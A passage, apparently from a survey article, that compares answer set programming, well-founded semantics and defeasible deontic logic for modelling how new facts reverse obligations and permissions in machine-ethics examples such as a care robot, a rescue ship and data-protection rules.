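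Another variant adds only the fact that the soldiers would find "Madrid" credible. Icard and colleagues use it to show that a theory based on expected consequences ranks Madrid above the cemetery. But the program computes expected consequences from Pablo's beliefs, which already include that fact, and it ranks Madrid higher in the original story too. The new fact goes into the description of the real world, so it can affect only judgements based on actual consequences.

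Verdicts can also change because the programmers revise the program. Slides for an earlier version, *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025), report verdicts on the same two lies under the same five theories. Two of the ten verdicts differ from those of 2026. An auditor who compared only the story and the verdicts could easily mistake these changes for an effect of new facts.

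Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Honest but Wrong*, deal with an agent whose beliefs change after it has acted. A legal assistant tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then learns that it is 15. Silence would make the client miss the deadline, so the consequentialist rules require a retraction. If the program also contains the fact `too_late`, a correction no longer helps:

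```
corrected :- retract, not too_late.
relies    :- informed, credible, not corrected.
```

In this simplified form of their rules, `too_late` blocks the correction, so the client relies on the wrong date whatever the assistant does. Both options lead to the same harm, so the harm-based obligation to retract disappears. A separate duty not to let others keep believing what one no longer believes still requires the retraction. The `too_late` case only adds to the later beliefs and leaves the rules unchanged.

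### Rules learned from cases

The customer-service chatbot in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) learns its rules, whereas the programs described so far use rules that someone wrote. It learns through inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that fit labelled examples. A trainer supplies the facts of a conversation and the verdict, and the system revises its rules to match.

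The first example is an answer that promotes a product as a healthy way to lose weight without evidence. The trainer labels it unethical, and the system learns a rule that is far too broad:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V).
```

Under this rule, anything the chatbot answers is unethical. The second example is an answer with supporting evidence, which the trainer labels as not unethical. The system then adds a condition:

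```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), not_supportEvidence(V).
```

After two further examples there is a second rule, which covers answers that spread false beliefs.

A new fact, such as `not_supportEvidence(a)`, can change the verdict on answer `a` without changing the rule. A new labelled case can change the rule itself, and so change the verdicts on earlier answers even when nothing new has been learned about them. Unlike an ordinary fact, the label also gives the correct verdict for the new case.

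The example also shows why it matters which negation a learned rule contains, since neither reading of `not_supportEvidence` fits the whole sequence of cases. The third case is an answer that exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, with no entry about evidence either way. The trainer labels it unethical, and the rule stays unchanged. If `not_supportEvidence` must be stated, the rule does not cover this case. If a missing entry is enough, the rule covers it but also classifies the fourth answer as unethical, which the trainer labels acceptable.

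Dyoub and colleagues used a small set of examples they had created themselves and left testing in real conversations for later. Earlier systems also learned from cases. The 2020 survey by Dyoub and colleagues describes MedEthEx, which advises on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medication. Both use the strength of the duties involved to learn when one action takes precedence over another. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) still proposes combining rules written in advance with rules learned continually from cases.

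### Language models as authors of facts and rules

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a language model, Gemma-4 31B, to extract ethical dilemmas from text and write each as constraints for Z3, a solver that checks whether logical statements can all be true together. The model is prompted to give the facts of the situation and two competing duties, which should contradict each other where possible.

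This format works well for detecting conflicts, but new facts can't reverse its conclusions as they can in an answer set program. The constraints are written in classical logic, which is monotonic, so an exception can lift a duty only if someone changes the formula.

*PrologMCP* (2026) gives language-model agents access to Prolog for general reasoning, not specifically for ethics. Its prompt for models that answer questions from facts and rules adopts the closed-world assumption but gives "not" two meanings. In a question, "not" is ordinary negation as failure. In the body of a rule, "not X" is true if X is not among the facts stated at the start, even if other rules derive X.

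The second meaning of "not" would disable the care robot's safeguards, because its program derives `forbidden` from other rules and never states it as a fact. If an allergic patient asked for the drug, a model following the prompt would conclude that the drug is both forbidden and permitted, so adding the allergy could never withdraw the permission. The model would also derive the duty to alert a nurse, because `permitted` is not a stated fact either. A designer who lets a language model write or apply such rules needs to check which meaning of "not" the model uses, since both give the same answer whenever the negated condition is a plain fact rather than a derived conclusion.

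### Few cases and scripted changes

Most of the evidence comes from a few dilemmas that researchers built by hand. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, criticize the field's reliance on thought experiments with few relevant factors, few possible actions and certain outcomes. They contrast these with a decision on compulsory vaccination, where the reasoning changes if many people turn out to be allergic to the vaccine, and again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. They argue that existing programs are far from handling such details.

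Programs that handle a stream of incoming facts are rarer still. The fog story contains several updates in a row, but Saptawijaya and Pereira scripted each of them. Their chapter *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality* describes an earlier design that lets an agent consult sensors or other agents and then deliberate again. It also reports that EthEl ran on a real robot, which could find a patient, bring the medication and email an overseer if necessary. Icard and colleagues supply the legal assistant's revised beliefs by hand and leave deriving them from its observations to future work.

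## Does the reversal depend on the kind of permission and the semantics?

A new fact can bring two obligations into conflict. Whether a permission still holds then depends on what "permitted" means and on the semantics, the method for drawing conclusions from a program.

### A rescue ship with two conflicting duties

Governatori takes an example from the Mediterranean. In 2019 the Sea Watch 3, a ship run by a non-governmental organisation, was on a mission to rescue migrants when the Italian government banned it from such rescues in the Italian contiguous zone, a belt of sea near the coast. But maritime law requires a ship near a vessel in distress to assist it. In the notation used here, with `must_refrain` for a duty not to assist, the rules are:

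```
must_assist  :- distress, near, not must_refrain.
must_refrain :- migrants, banned_zone, not must_assist.

may_assist   :- not must_refrain.
may_refrain  :- not must_assist.
```

The last two rules express weak permission. The "not" conditions in the first two rules let each duty block the other. Without them, the program could derive both duties at once. Governatori's programs contain a constraint against opposite obligations, so a program that derived both would have no answer set.

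Suppose a vessel carrying migrants is in distress near the ship, outside the banned zone. The facts are `distress`, `near` and `migrants`. The program cannot derive `must_refrain`, so it derives `must_assist` and `may_assist`.

If the same thing happens inside the zone, the facts also include `banned_zone`, and the program has two answer sets. Leaving out the facts, they are:

- {must_assist, may_assist}
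- {must_refrain, may_refrain}

`may_assist` belongs to only one of them, so it is no longer a sceptical conclusion, but `must_refrain` is not one either. The new fact has withdrawn the permission to assist without establishing a prohibition. In the care robot's program, by contrast, the permission disappeared because the program derived a prohibition.

### Governatori's theorem

The ship's case is an instance of a general result. Governatori proves that when two rules impose opposite obligations and nothing ranks them, neither weak permission follows under the sceptical answer-set semantics. The same holds under the well-founded semantics, described below.

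Every answer set contains exactly one of the two duties. It contains at least one because if either duty is missing, the other follows, and it cannot contain both because each duty blocks the other. There are therefore two kinds of answer set, and each contains only the weak permission to do what its own duty requires, so neither weak permission belongs to every answer set.

This is surprising, because weak permission was supposed to be the failure to conclude the opposite obligation. The program does fail to conclude `must_refrain`, yet `may_assist` does not follow. The word "fail" covers two different tests here. A sceptical conclusion must hold in every answer set, and `must_refrain` does not. The condition `not must_refrain` applies to each answer set separately and fails in the one that contains `must_refrain`, so `may_assist` does not hold in every answer set either.

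Governatori proves the same result for structured argumentation, in which a conclusion stands if its argument survives attacks from other arguments. Every weak permission has an argument by default, and any argument for the opposite obligation attacks it. Two conflicting obligations with no ranking between them also attack each other, so neither is permanently defeated and neither weak permission stands.

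The theorem needs a qualification, because Governatori states it for any program that contains the two conflicting rules, but the proof considers a program that contains nothing else about the action. An independent reason for one of the duties would settle the conflict. For example, an Italian court held that maritime law prevailed in this case. If someone records that ruling by entering `must_assist` as a fact, the program can no longer derive `must_refrain`, and `may_assist` returns. A superiority relation between the two rules could settle all such cases.

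### The well-founded semantics

Answer sets represent a conflict by splitting into alternatives. The well-founded semantics instead produces a single result, in which each statement is true, false or undefined. Apt and Bol describe a way to compute it:

1. Mark a statement as true if the program can derive it using only rules without "not".
2. Mark a statement as false if the program could not derive it even with every "not" condition removed.
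3. Simplify the program. Delete each rule that has a false condition, and remove the true conditions from the remaining rules.
4. Repeat these steps until they settle nothing new. Any remaining statement is undefined.

Outside the banned zone, the first round marks `must_refrain` as false, because its rule requires `banned_zone`. This makes `not must_refrain` true, so the next round derives `must_assist` and `may_assist`. The round after that marks `may_refrain` as false. The result matches the program's only answer set.

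Inside the zone, the first round settles only the facts. Neither duty is true yet, because its rule has a "not" condition, and neither is false, because each would follow if the "not" conditions were removed. The second round changes nothing, so the process stops with both duties and both permissions undefined.

*Well-Founded Semantics Coincides With Three-Valued Stable Semantics* (Przymusinski, 1989) relates this result to answer sets. If the answer-set test also allows guesses in which some statements are undefined, three guesses pass for the rules `a :- not b` and `b :- not a`: `a` true and `b` false, `b` true and `a` false, and both undefined. Of the guesses that pass, the well-founded result is always the one that settles the least. Governatori's proof uses this fact. If we guess that both duties are undefined, every "not" condition is undefined too, and applying the rules gives the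 same guess.

The well-founded semantics handles a fault in one part of a program better. In an example from Przymusinski, `work`, `tired` and `sleep` depend on each other in a circle of three "not" conditions, and the program separately includes the fact that the worker has been paid. The program has no answer set, so the answer set semantics gives no usable verdict, even about pay. The well-founded semantics leaves the three circular statements undefined but still concludes that the worker has been paid. Likewise, it would leave `p` undefined in the careless laundry rule `p :- not p` without changing any verdict about medication.

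But it also misses some conclusions that all answer sets share. Suppose the captain must record the decision in the log whichever duty applies:

```
must_log :- must_assist.
must_log :- must_refrain.
```

Outside the zone, `must_log` follows under both semantics. Inside it, each answer set contains one of the two duties, so `must_log` belongs to both and remains a sceptical conclusion. Under the well-founded semantics, `must_log` becomes undefined because neither duty is settled. Adding the fact `banned_zone` therefore withdraws the duty to keep a record only under the well-founded semantics. This pattern comes from Apt and Bol, who call it a drawback of that semantics.

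### The duty to keep clear

In Governatori's version of maritime law, a ship that may refrain from assisting must alert the authorities and keep clear of the rescue area. The second half of that duty can be written as:

```
must_keep_clear :- may_refrain.
```

Outside the banned zone, the ship must assist, so the program derives no duty to keep clear. Inside the zone, `must_keep_clear` appears only in the answer set that contains `must_refrain`. A captain who alerts the authorities and stays close by therefore breaks no duty that the program can establish.

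Governatori also considers a different wording, under which a ship must keep clear if the duty to assist does not hold, and suggests that the conflict might then trigger the duty to keep clear. In an answer set program, the new wording makes no difference because it replaces the condition `may_refrain` with `not must_assist`, which is how the program already defines `may_refrain`.

Defeasible logic derives nothing from two conflicting rules unless one is stronger. Governatori and colleagues describe a park with one rule that forbids vehicles to enter and another that requires them to enter in an emergency. If both rules apply and neither is stronger, the logic derives neither obligation, so it counts both entering and staying out as weakly permitted. The emergency thus turns a prohibition into a permission. In an answer set program with the same two rules, the emergency would remove the prohibition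 without creating a permission.

The table applies each reading to the ship once `banned_zone` is among the facts.

| Reading | `may_assist` | `may_refrain` | `must_keep_clear` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds in every answer set | no | no | no |
| Holds in at least one answer set | yes | yes | yes |
| Well-founded semantics | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Defeasible logic, rules unranked | yes | yes | yes |

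The two rows of "yes" differ because no single answer set contains both `may_assist` and `must_keep_clear`, whereas defeasible logic derives them together. Under defeasible logic, the ship may therefore assist but must also stay out of the area where it would do so.

Governatori concludes that the well-founded and answer-set approaches cannot properly model all deontic reasoning. This follows only if an unresolved conflict should produce a permission, and Governatori also describes the option of drawing no conclusion from it. The better choice probably depends on what is at stake. If an allergy forbids a drug and a doctor's order requires it, deriving a permission from the conflict would let a robot give a possibly fatal drug. In the rescue case, a ship that waits for a permission might leave people to drown.

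The kind of permission also matters here. Governatori's rule about keeping clear does not require that a vessel be in distress. If the rule refers to weak permission, a ship alone on an empty sea may refrain from assisting because nothing obliges it to assist, so it must keep clear even though there is no rescue. If the ship is outside the banned zone, adding `distress` and `near` then removes that duty. If the rule refers to strong permission, the lone ship has no duty to keep clear because no norm expressly permits it to refrain from assisting, and adding the same two facts does not change this.

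### Feeding logged verdicts back as facts

Suppose a program concludes both A and B, and someone then adds A as a fact. Adding A provides no new information, so one would expect the program to still conclude B. This property is called cautious monotony. It is much weaker than monotonicity because it only covers adding facts that the program had already derived.

Sceptical conclusions from answer sets do not always have this property. Abrantes and Pereira (2014), in *Properties of Stable Model Semantics Extensions*, discuss a program with four rules, shown here with a different letter for one statement:

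```
a :- not b.
b :- not a.
p :- not p.
p :- a.
```

The first two rules offer a choice between `a` and `b`. The third leaves no answer set unless another rule or fact supports `p`, and the fourth supports `p` if `a` is chosen. So the only answer set is `{a, p}`, and `a` and `p` are both sceptical conclusions.

Now store `p` as a fact. The table gives the result of the answer-set test before and after.

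| Guess | What follows from the original reduct | What follows with `p` stored |
|---|---|---|
| {a, p} | {a, p}: **passes** | {a, p}: **passes** |
| {b} | {b, p}: fails | {b, p}: fails |
| {b, p} | {b}: fails | {b, p}: **passes** |

The program now has a second answer set, {b, p}, and `a` is no longer a sceptical conclusion.

This could do harm in a care robot. Let `a` mean that the robot calls a nurse, `b` that it acts alone, and `p` that someone has approved the treatment. The program requires approval, and calling the nurse is the only way to get it, so the robot has to call. The program also derives `p`, meaning that there will be approval. If the robot's software then logs `p` and feeds it back as a fact, the program treats the expected approval as already given and no longer requires the robot to call anyone.

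The earlier example with `give`, `withhold` and `logged` also violated cautious monotony, but there the stored statement was a condition of the rule for `withhold`. Here, no rule for `b` contains `p`. A programmer who checked only the rules that use `p` as a condition could miss the danger.

Storing a sceptical conclusion as a fact can remove a duty or prohibition from the sceptical conclusions, but it cannot add one. Turner notes that if a statement belongs to an answer set, that set remains an answer set when the statement is added as a fact. A sceptical conclusion belongs to every answer set, so storing it removes none of them. It may create new answer sets, however, and any conclusion missing from a new set is no longer sceptical.

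Abrantes and Pereira trace the failure to a mismatch between a part of a program and the whole. The first two rules alone have the answer set {b}, but no answer set of the whole program extends it. For a family of semantics that includes answer sets, they show that such a mismatch occurs exactly when some programs have no answer set, and that it always leads to violations of cautious monotony. Constraints are useful for expressing prohibitions because they rule out alternatives that the rest of the program allows, but this also makes stored verdicts risky.

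The problem does not arise under the well-founded semantics, which leaves `a`, `b` and `p` undefined in the four-rule program, so there is no approval to log. Apt and Bol report from work by Dix that this semantics also satisfies a stronger property than cautious monotony. Under this property, a new fact can remove a conclusion, including a verdict, only if the program previously counted that fact as false. The ship's permission could be reversed because the program counted `banned_zone` as false until someone added it.

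A designer who wants to store verdicts has several options:

- **Store only what the well-founded semantics settles.** Turner reports a result by John Schlipf that adding a statement that is true under this semantics leaves the answer sets unchanged.
- **Check the cycles.** Turner proves that a finite program keeps cautious monotony if no cycle in its rules contains an odd number of "not" conditions. The ship's four rules pass, since their only cycle contains two. A program with constraints does not pass, because each constraint is an odd cycle.
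- **Log under another name.** If the software records `logged_p` and no rule derives `p` from it, the log cannot affect the verdict.

The first two options protect only against the act of storing, so a stored permission would still survive a later allergy entry, as it did for the care robot. Only the third option prevents that too.

### Permissions written as constraints

In the four-rule program, the third rule, `p :- not p`, has the same effect as the constraint `:- not p`, which Gupta and colleagues use to express an obligation to do p. They also translate prohibitions and permissions into constraints. If an agent can do p, explicitly not do p, or leave the matter unrecorded, their three constraints have these effects.

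| Norm | Constraint | {p} | { } | {-p} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p is obligatory | `:- not p` | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| p is permitted | `:- -p` | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| p is forbidden | `:- not -p` | rejected | rejected | accepted |

The row for permission is odd because its constraint rejects any answer set in which the agent explicitly does not do the permitted action, though someone with permission is normally free not to act. Gupta and colleagues point out that the constraint accepts both {p} and the empty set, which they regard as consistent with p being possible. But the empty set only represents a case in which the program has no information about p.

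The authorised engineer's permission to enter the building site can be written as the constraint `:- -enter`. If the engineer stays in the office and someone logs `-enter`, the program has no answer set. An unused permission therefore makes the program inconsistent, but only if its non-use is recorded.

The closed-world assumption makes this worse by removing the third option. If the program contains the line `-enter :- not enter`, any answer set without `enter` also contains `-enter`. The constraint rejects any such answer set, so the only acceptable course is to enter the site, which turns the permission into an obligation.

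The trouble comes from translating permission into a constraint. In standard deontic logic, an action is permitted if the agent does it in at least one acceptable world. A constraint applies to each answer set separately, so it cannot require that at least one of them contain the action.

For the same reason, a new fact that triggers a permission can reduce the agent's options. Under the translation of Gupta and colleagues, the site's general ban and the permission for authorised staff become:

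```
:- not -enter.
:- -enter, authorised.
```

Without `authorised`, the program correctly accepts only staying out. Adding `authorised` should make entering acceptable too, but it leaves the program with no answer set, because the ban still requires `-enter` while the permission now rules it out.

Gupta and colleagues' method for exceptions avoids this. The ban becomes `:- not -enter, not authorised`, and the permission needs no constraint of its own. When `authorised` is a fact, the engineer may enter or stay out, and the log can record either. Treating strong permission as an exception that disables a prohibition therefore produces the expected reversal.

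Their translation has a similar problem when a norm is a condition of another norm. In one of their examples, anyone who is required to wear a hazmat suit must evacuate when the alarm sounds. The condition "is required to wear a suit" becomes simply "wears a suit":

```
:- hazmat, alarm, not evacuate.
:- hazardous_area, not hazmat.
```

Gupta and colleagues say that people in a safe area do not have to evacuate. But if someone there chooses to put on a hazmat suit, adding the fact `hazmat` creates a duty to evacuate. The fact records that the person is wearing a suit, but the rule was supposed to depend on whether the person has to wear one.

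Their longest example concerns a borrowed electric car. John must return it with the same battery charge, but he may ignore the charge if the battery needs replacing. Gupta and colleagues give two versions of the program, one without variables and one with them. In both, the duty applies only if the program derives `-ignore_battery_level`, but they derive it differently:

```
-ignore_battery_level :- -needBatteryChange.           % without variables
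-ignore_battery_level(C) :- not needBatteryChange(C).  % with variables
```

These are the cautious and permissive rules from the railway crossing, now controlling an obligation. In the version without variables, John may return the car with less charge if nobody has checked the battery. A mechanic's report that the battery needs replacing changes nothing, but a report that it is fine creates a duty to maintain the charge. In the version with variables, John has that duty even if nobody has checked the battery. A report that the battery needs replacing lifts the duty, and a report that the battery is fine leaves it in place.

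## How does defeasible deontic logic model the same reversals?

In the care robot's program, each exception is a "not" condition inside the rule it limits. In defeasible deontic logic, a programmer instead writes each norm as a separate rule and states which rule prevails when two conflict. This section describes the version in which Governatori and colleagues defined weak and strong permission.

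### Facts, rules and a ranking

A theory in this logic has three parts: facts, rules, and a superiority relation, which says which of two conflicting rules prevails. Rules come in three kinds, written here with different arrows:

- `a =>O b` is an obligation rule. If `a` holds, `b` is obligatory.
- `a =>P b` is a permission rule. If `a` holds, `b` is permitted.
- `a ~> b` is a defeater. If `a` holds, it can block an obligation to do the opposite of `b`, but it does not support `b` itself.

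A prohibition is an obligation to refrain, as in `allergic =>O -give`. All these rules are defeasible, meaning a contrary rule can stop them from taking effect. The superiority relation lists pairs such as `r2 > r1`, which means that r2 prevails over r1.

An example from Governatori and colleagues shows why permissions need their own rules. The law bans U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign allows them. If the exception were written as an obligation rule ranked above the ban, every driver who saw the sign would have to make a U-turn. A permission rule or a defeater lifts the ban without creating that duty. Two permission rules never conflict, since an agent may be free both to act and to refrain.

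### Proving an obligation or a permission

A rule is applicable when all its conditions hold, and discarded when at least one fails. A plain condition such as `allergic` must be among the facts. A rule can also have deontic conditions. The condition `O(x)` requires a proof that x is obligatory, and `-P(x)` requires a proof that the theory cannot establish that x is permitted.

These rules contain no negation as failure, but the rule about allergies is still discarded if nobody has recorded an allergy, just as it would be if the patient had none.

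An action is provably obligatory if the obligation is among the facts. Otherwise, proving it requires that no fact contradict the obligation, that an applicable obligation rule support it, and that every rule for the opposite be either discarded or weaker than some applicable rule for the action. Only an obligation rule can override an opposing permission rule or defeater.

In symbols, F is the set of facts, ~q is the opposite of q, RO[q] and RP[q] are the obligation and permission rules for q, and R[q] contains all rules for q, including defeaters. "+∂O q" means that q is provably obligatory:

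```
+∂O q  if  O(q) ∈ F,  or all of these hold:
  (1) O(~q), -O(q) and P(~q) are not in F
  (2) some r ∈ RO[q] is applicable
  (3) for every s ∈ R[~q]:
        s is discarded, or
        some applicable t ∈ R[q] has t > s
        (t ∈ RO[q] if s is a permission rule or defeater)
```

The test for a permission is easier to pass. An action is provably permitted if the permission is a fact. Otherwise, the proof requires that no fact contradicts the permission, that an applicable permission rule supports it, and that every obligation rule for the opposite is discarded or defeated. Permission rules for the opposite do not block the proof.

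```
+∂P q  if  P(q) ∈ F,  or all of these hold:
  (1) O(~q) and -P(q) are not in F
  (2) some r ∈ RP[q] is applicable
  (3) for every s ∈ RO[~q]:
        s is discarded, or
        some applicable t ∈ R[q] has t > s
```

Each test has a negative counterpart, written −∂O or −∂P, which proves that the positive conclusion cannot be derived. It comes from swapping "and" with "or", "some" with "every", and "applicable" with "discarded" in the positive test. For example, −∂P `give` holds if every permission rule for giving the drug is discarded, or if an applicable rule against giving it remains unbeaten. An action is weakly permitted when −∂O holds for its opposite.

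In defeasible deontic logic, failure needs its own proof, so a badly written rule does less damage than in an answer set program. The rule `-O(p) =>O p` makes p obligatory if p is provably not obligatory. Neither "p is obligatory" nor "p is not obligatory" can be proved, because each proof would need the other first, but all unrelated verdicts are unaffected. The similar rule `p :- not p` could leave an answer set program with no verdicts.

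### The care robot again

The robot's norms about the drug now look like this:

```
r1: requested              =>P give
r2: allergic               =>O -give
r3: allergic, desensitised =>P give
r4: requested, -P(give)    =>O alert

r2 > r1,  r3 > r2
```

| Facts | Applicable rules about giving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `requested` | r1 | giving is permitted |
| `requested`, `allergic` | r1, r2 | not giving is obligatory, and so is the alert |
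| `requested`, `allergic`, `desensitised` | r1, r2, r3 | giving is permitted |

With the request alone, r2 is discarded and r1 yields the permission. Once `allergic` is added, r2 supports a duty not to give the drug. Rule r2 beats r1, the only applicable opposing rule, so the duty is provable and the permission is not. Rule r4 then creates the duty to alert a nurse. After `desensitised` is added, r3 beats r2, which restores the permission and discards r4. These are the same three verdicts as before.

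The two versions differ, however, for an allergic, desensitised patient who has not asked for the drug. The original program requires a request for every permission, whereas r3 permits giving the drug without one. Turning r3 into a defeater, `allergic, desensitised ~> give`, removes the difference. The defeater lifts the prohibition, and the permission still has to come from r1. (Governatori and colleagues also describe a variant of the logic in which a defeater can itself establish a permission, and there the difference would return.)

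What the programmer gains is that new exceptions leave the old rules untouched. Suppose desensitisation can lapse. In the original program, the programmer had to replace the fact `desensitised` with a rule. Here it is enough to add one rule and one ranking:

```
r5: allergic, lapsed =>O -give
r5 > r3
```

The duty not to give the drug is provable even though r5 is not ranked above r1, because r2 beats r1 and r5 beats r3. Rules on the same side can defeat the opposing rules together, so no single rule has to beat every opponent.

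### Where the ranking comes from

This approach requires someone to supply the ranking. If the programmer forgets `r2 > r1` and an allergic patient requests the drug, r1 blocks the duty to refrain and r2 blocks the explicit permission. The theory cannot prove a duty to refrain, so giving the drug is weakly permitted, and a robot that acts on weak permissions could give it.

This follows from how the logic treats unresolved conflicts, and it makes new permission rules risky. A new permission rule removes a prohibition if it applies and is not outranked. A programmer who adds an exception can therefore lift a prohibition by accident, without editing it or ranking anything above it.

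Sometimes rules can be ranked by their content. In *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent let more specific norms override more general ones. In an example they adapt from traffic law, vehicles longer than 12 metres may not be driven, but a vehicle may exceed the limit by up to 500 millimetres because of aerodynamic devices. Driving a vehicle is therefore forbidden once we learn that it is over 12 metres long, and permitted again if we then learn that the excess is within 500 millimetres and due to such devices.

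The same principle would rank r3 above r2, because r3 has all of r2's conditions and one more. It cannot rank r2 above r1, because a request and an allergy are independent conditions. Someone has to make the medical and moral judgement that the allergy matters more than the request.

### One fact, two kinds of change

A new fact can create an obligation in two ways. It can trigger an exception that overrides a norm, or it can record a violation, which leaves the norm in force and triggers a contrary-to-duty obligation.

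Ciabattoni and colleagues give an example based on European data-protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it has processed them unlawfully, it must erase them. The company also has an agreement with a customer to keep the data, provided that it processes them lawfully. In defeasible deontic logic, this can be written as:

```
g1:           =>O lawful
g2: O(lawful) =>O -erase
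g3: -lawful   =>O erase
g3 > g2
```

Rule g1 has no conditions, so it always applies. Rule g2 applies on the assumption that the company will do its duty. So before anyone knows how the company handled the data, the company has a duty to process them lawfully and a duty not to erase them.

Now an investigator adds the fact `-lawful`. Rule g3 becomes applicable and overrides g2, so a duty to erase the data replaces the duty to keep them. A company that erases the data therefore does not breach its duty to keep them. The duty to process lawfully remains, because no rule opposes g1 and a fact about what happened does not cancel an obligation. The unlawful processing violates that duty, and the duty to erase is the contrary-to-duty obligation.

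Some deontic logics handle this example poorly. Ciabattoni and colleagues tested it in three systems devised by the logician Lennart Åqvist, which rank possible worlds from better to worse. When they entered the unlawful processing as an ordinary fact, the duty to erase did not follow. When they entered it as a settled fact that can no longer change, both the duty to erase and the duty not to erase followed. This made two of the systems inconsistent and made everything obligatory in the third.

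Their solution includes a "deliberative" obligation, which concerns only matters that the known facts leave open. Before the discovery, the company has deliberative obligations to process the data lawfully and to keep them. Afterwards, its only deliberative obligation is to erase them. The company can no longer choose to process those data lawfully, but the norm requiring lawful processing can still be used to judge what it did.

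### When "not" hides a violation

An answer set program can lose this distinction if the programmer uses "not" for both kinds of change:

```
must_be_lawful :- not exempt, not unlawful.
must_erase     :- unlawful.
must_report    :- must_be_lawful, unlawful.
```

The condition `not exempt` expresses an exception, and `not unlawful` is meant to handle a breach, but both work the same way in the program. Adding either `exempt` or `unlawful` removes the duty to process lawfully, so a company that breaches this duty is no longer bound by it, just as if it had been exempt from the start.

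The last rule, which requires a company to report a breach, can never apply because its first condition needs `unlawful` to be absent and its second needs it to be present. In *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre call this the drowning problem, in which the original norm disappears and leaves no violation from which to derive a fine.

Deleting `not unlawful` from the first rule fixes the program. The duty then still holds after the breach, as the care robot's prohibition did after somebody had given the drug, and the reporting rule can apply. But the programmer has to decide which facts are exceptions and which are breaches, because `not` is written the same way for both.

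### Obligations that compensate for a breach

Defeasible deontic logic has an operator, ⊗, for obligations that compensate for the violation of others. The rule `a =>O b ⊗ c` makes b obligatory if a holds. If b is violated, c becomes obligatory. Chains can be longer, as in an example from Governatori and colleagues about an unpaid invoice:

```
invoice =>O pay_in_7_days ⊗ pay_5%_interest ⊗ pay_10%_interest
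```

A customer who misses both the deadline and the later payment with 5 per cent interest, but then pays the full amount with 10 per cent interest, has complied with this rule, though less well than by paying on time. If the same duties are written as three separate rules, the customer has violated the first two. How the duties are written therefore affects an auditor's verdict even when the customer owes the same money.

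Separate rules seem better for the data-protection case. Under a chain `lawful ⊗ erase`, a company could process data unlawfully and still count as compliant by erasing the data afterwards.

An Australian credit law combines an exception with a compensating obligation. It forbids credit activity without a licence, on pain of a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units:

```
c1:         =>O -credit ⊗ penalty
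c2: licence =>P credit
c2 > c1
```

| Facts | Ban on credit activity | Duty to pay the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| none | in force | no |
| `licence` | lifted | no |
| `credit` | in force and violated | yes |
| `credit`, `licence` | lifted | no |

Adding `licence` overrides the ban, while adding `credit` violates it. In the last row, the licence removes the duty to pay because that penalty depends on the ban, which is no longer in force.

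The table follows the definitions in *Stable Normative Explanations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2022), under which the second duty in a chain applies only if the theory proves that the first was violated. The 2012 definitions count a duty as violated whenever its fulfilment is missing from the facts. Taken literally, they would make anyone without a recorded licence owe the penalty unless a fact stated that the person had refrained from credit activity. The two versions differ over missing facts in the same way as the two rules for the railway crossing, except that under the 2012 definitions a missing fact counts as a breach.

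### What it costs to compute

Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute all the conclusions of a theory in the 2012 logic grows in proportion to the theory's size, measured by its rules and the statements in them. This efficiency comes with a simple language, in which each rule concerns single actions or statements. The logic computes one set of conclusions without searching through alternative courses of action.

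Cabalar and colleagues stay closer to answer set programming. Their deontic equilibrium logic extends equilibrium logic, which defines answer sets in logical terms without the reduct. For every statement p, the extension adds the statements "p is obligatory" and "p is forbidden", each of which can also be explicitly false. If "p is forbidden" is explicitly false, then p is explicitly permitted.

This gives a clean way to keep exceptions and violations apart. In the notation used here, the rules for the cottage and its fence become:

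```
forbidden(fence)  :- not -forbidden(fence).
-forbidden(fence) :- by_the_sea.
must_be_white     :- fence, forbidden(fence).
```

The "not" in the first rule checks only for an explicit permission, so a seaside location lifts the ban but building a fence does not.

The logic also treats a dilemma differently before and after the act. Suppose fences are forbidden, but a cottage by the sea must have one. For a seaside cottage, the program has no acceptable answer set until someone records whether there is a fence. Either way, one norm is then violated, and the program can derive the consequences. This works well for judging a finished act but doesn't help an agent who still has to choose.

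These programs translate into ordinary answer set programs in linear time, so deciding whether an acceptable answer set exists is still NP-complete. If rule heads may contain alternatives joined by "or", the problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class in which even checking a candidate solution can require a hard search. The logic also simplifies a duty to phone or write to "there is a duty to phone, or there is a duty to write", although someone with the original duty may be free to do either.

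### Oughts as defaults

In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, Dennis and Perea del Olmo follow John Horty in treating a simple statement such as "You ought to get vaccinated" as a default. They implement this using a defeasible logic that translates easily into Prolog, the language they use.

One example concerns rules from the Covid-19 pandemic. Ms L. is unvaccinated, so she ought to get vaccinated, wear a mask and stay away from both work and the pub. Ms C. is also unvaccinated, but she is a key worker and has a medical reason not to have the vaccine. These two facts remove her duties to get vaccinated and to stay away from work, but she still ought to wear a mask and stay away from the pub.

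In the medical example, Mrs A., aged 88, has severe anaemia and may be bleeding internally. The program advises the doctor to obtain consent, examine and treat her, and consult her next of kin. Dennis and Perea del Olmo report that the advice stays the same when she refuses treatment, because anaemia casts doubt on her capacity to decide. If she also has a living will, the program no longer recommends anything.

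Their published proof conditions do not seem to support the result for the simple refusal. The refusal is entered as a fact, so it counts as proved whatever the rules imply about the patient's state of mind. The rule about refusals also outranks the duty to treat, so that duty should no longer hold. A better encoding would record only that Mrs A. said no and use a defeasible rule to derive that she validly refused.

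Another problem is that the rule about refusals is a defeater, so it can cancel the duty to treat but cannot create a duty not to treat. If the program used weak permission, a doctor could therefore treat Mrs A. against the wishes in her living will. Dennis and Perea del Olmo themselves point out a different weakness, that the program does not represent the order of actions. It recommends both obtaining consent and examining the patient, but does not require that consent come first or that the examination depend on it.

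### A calculus from 2025

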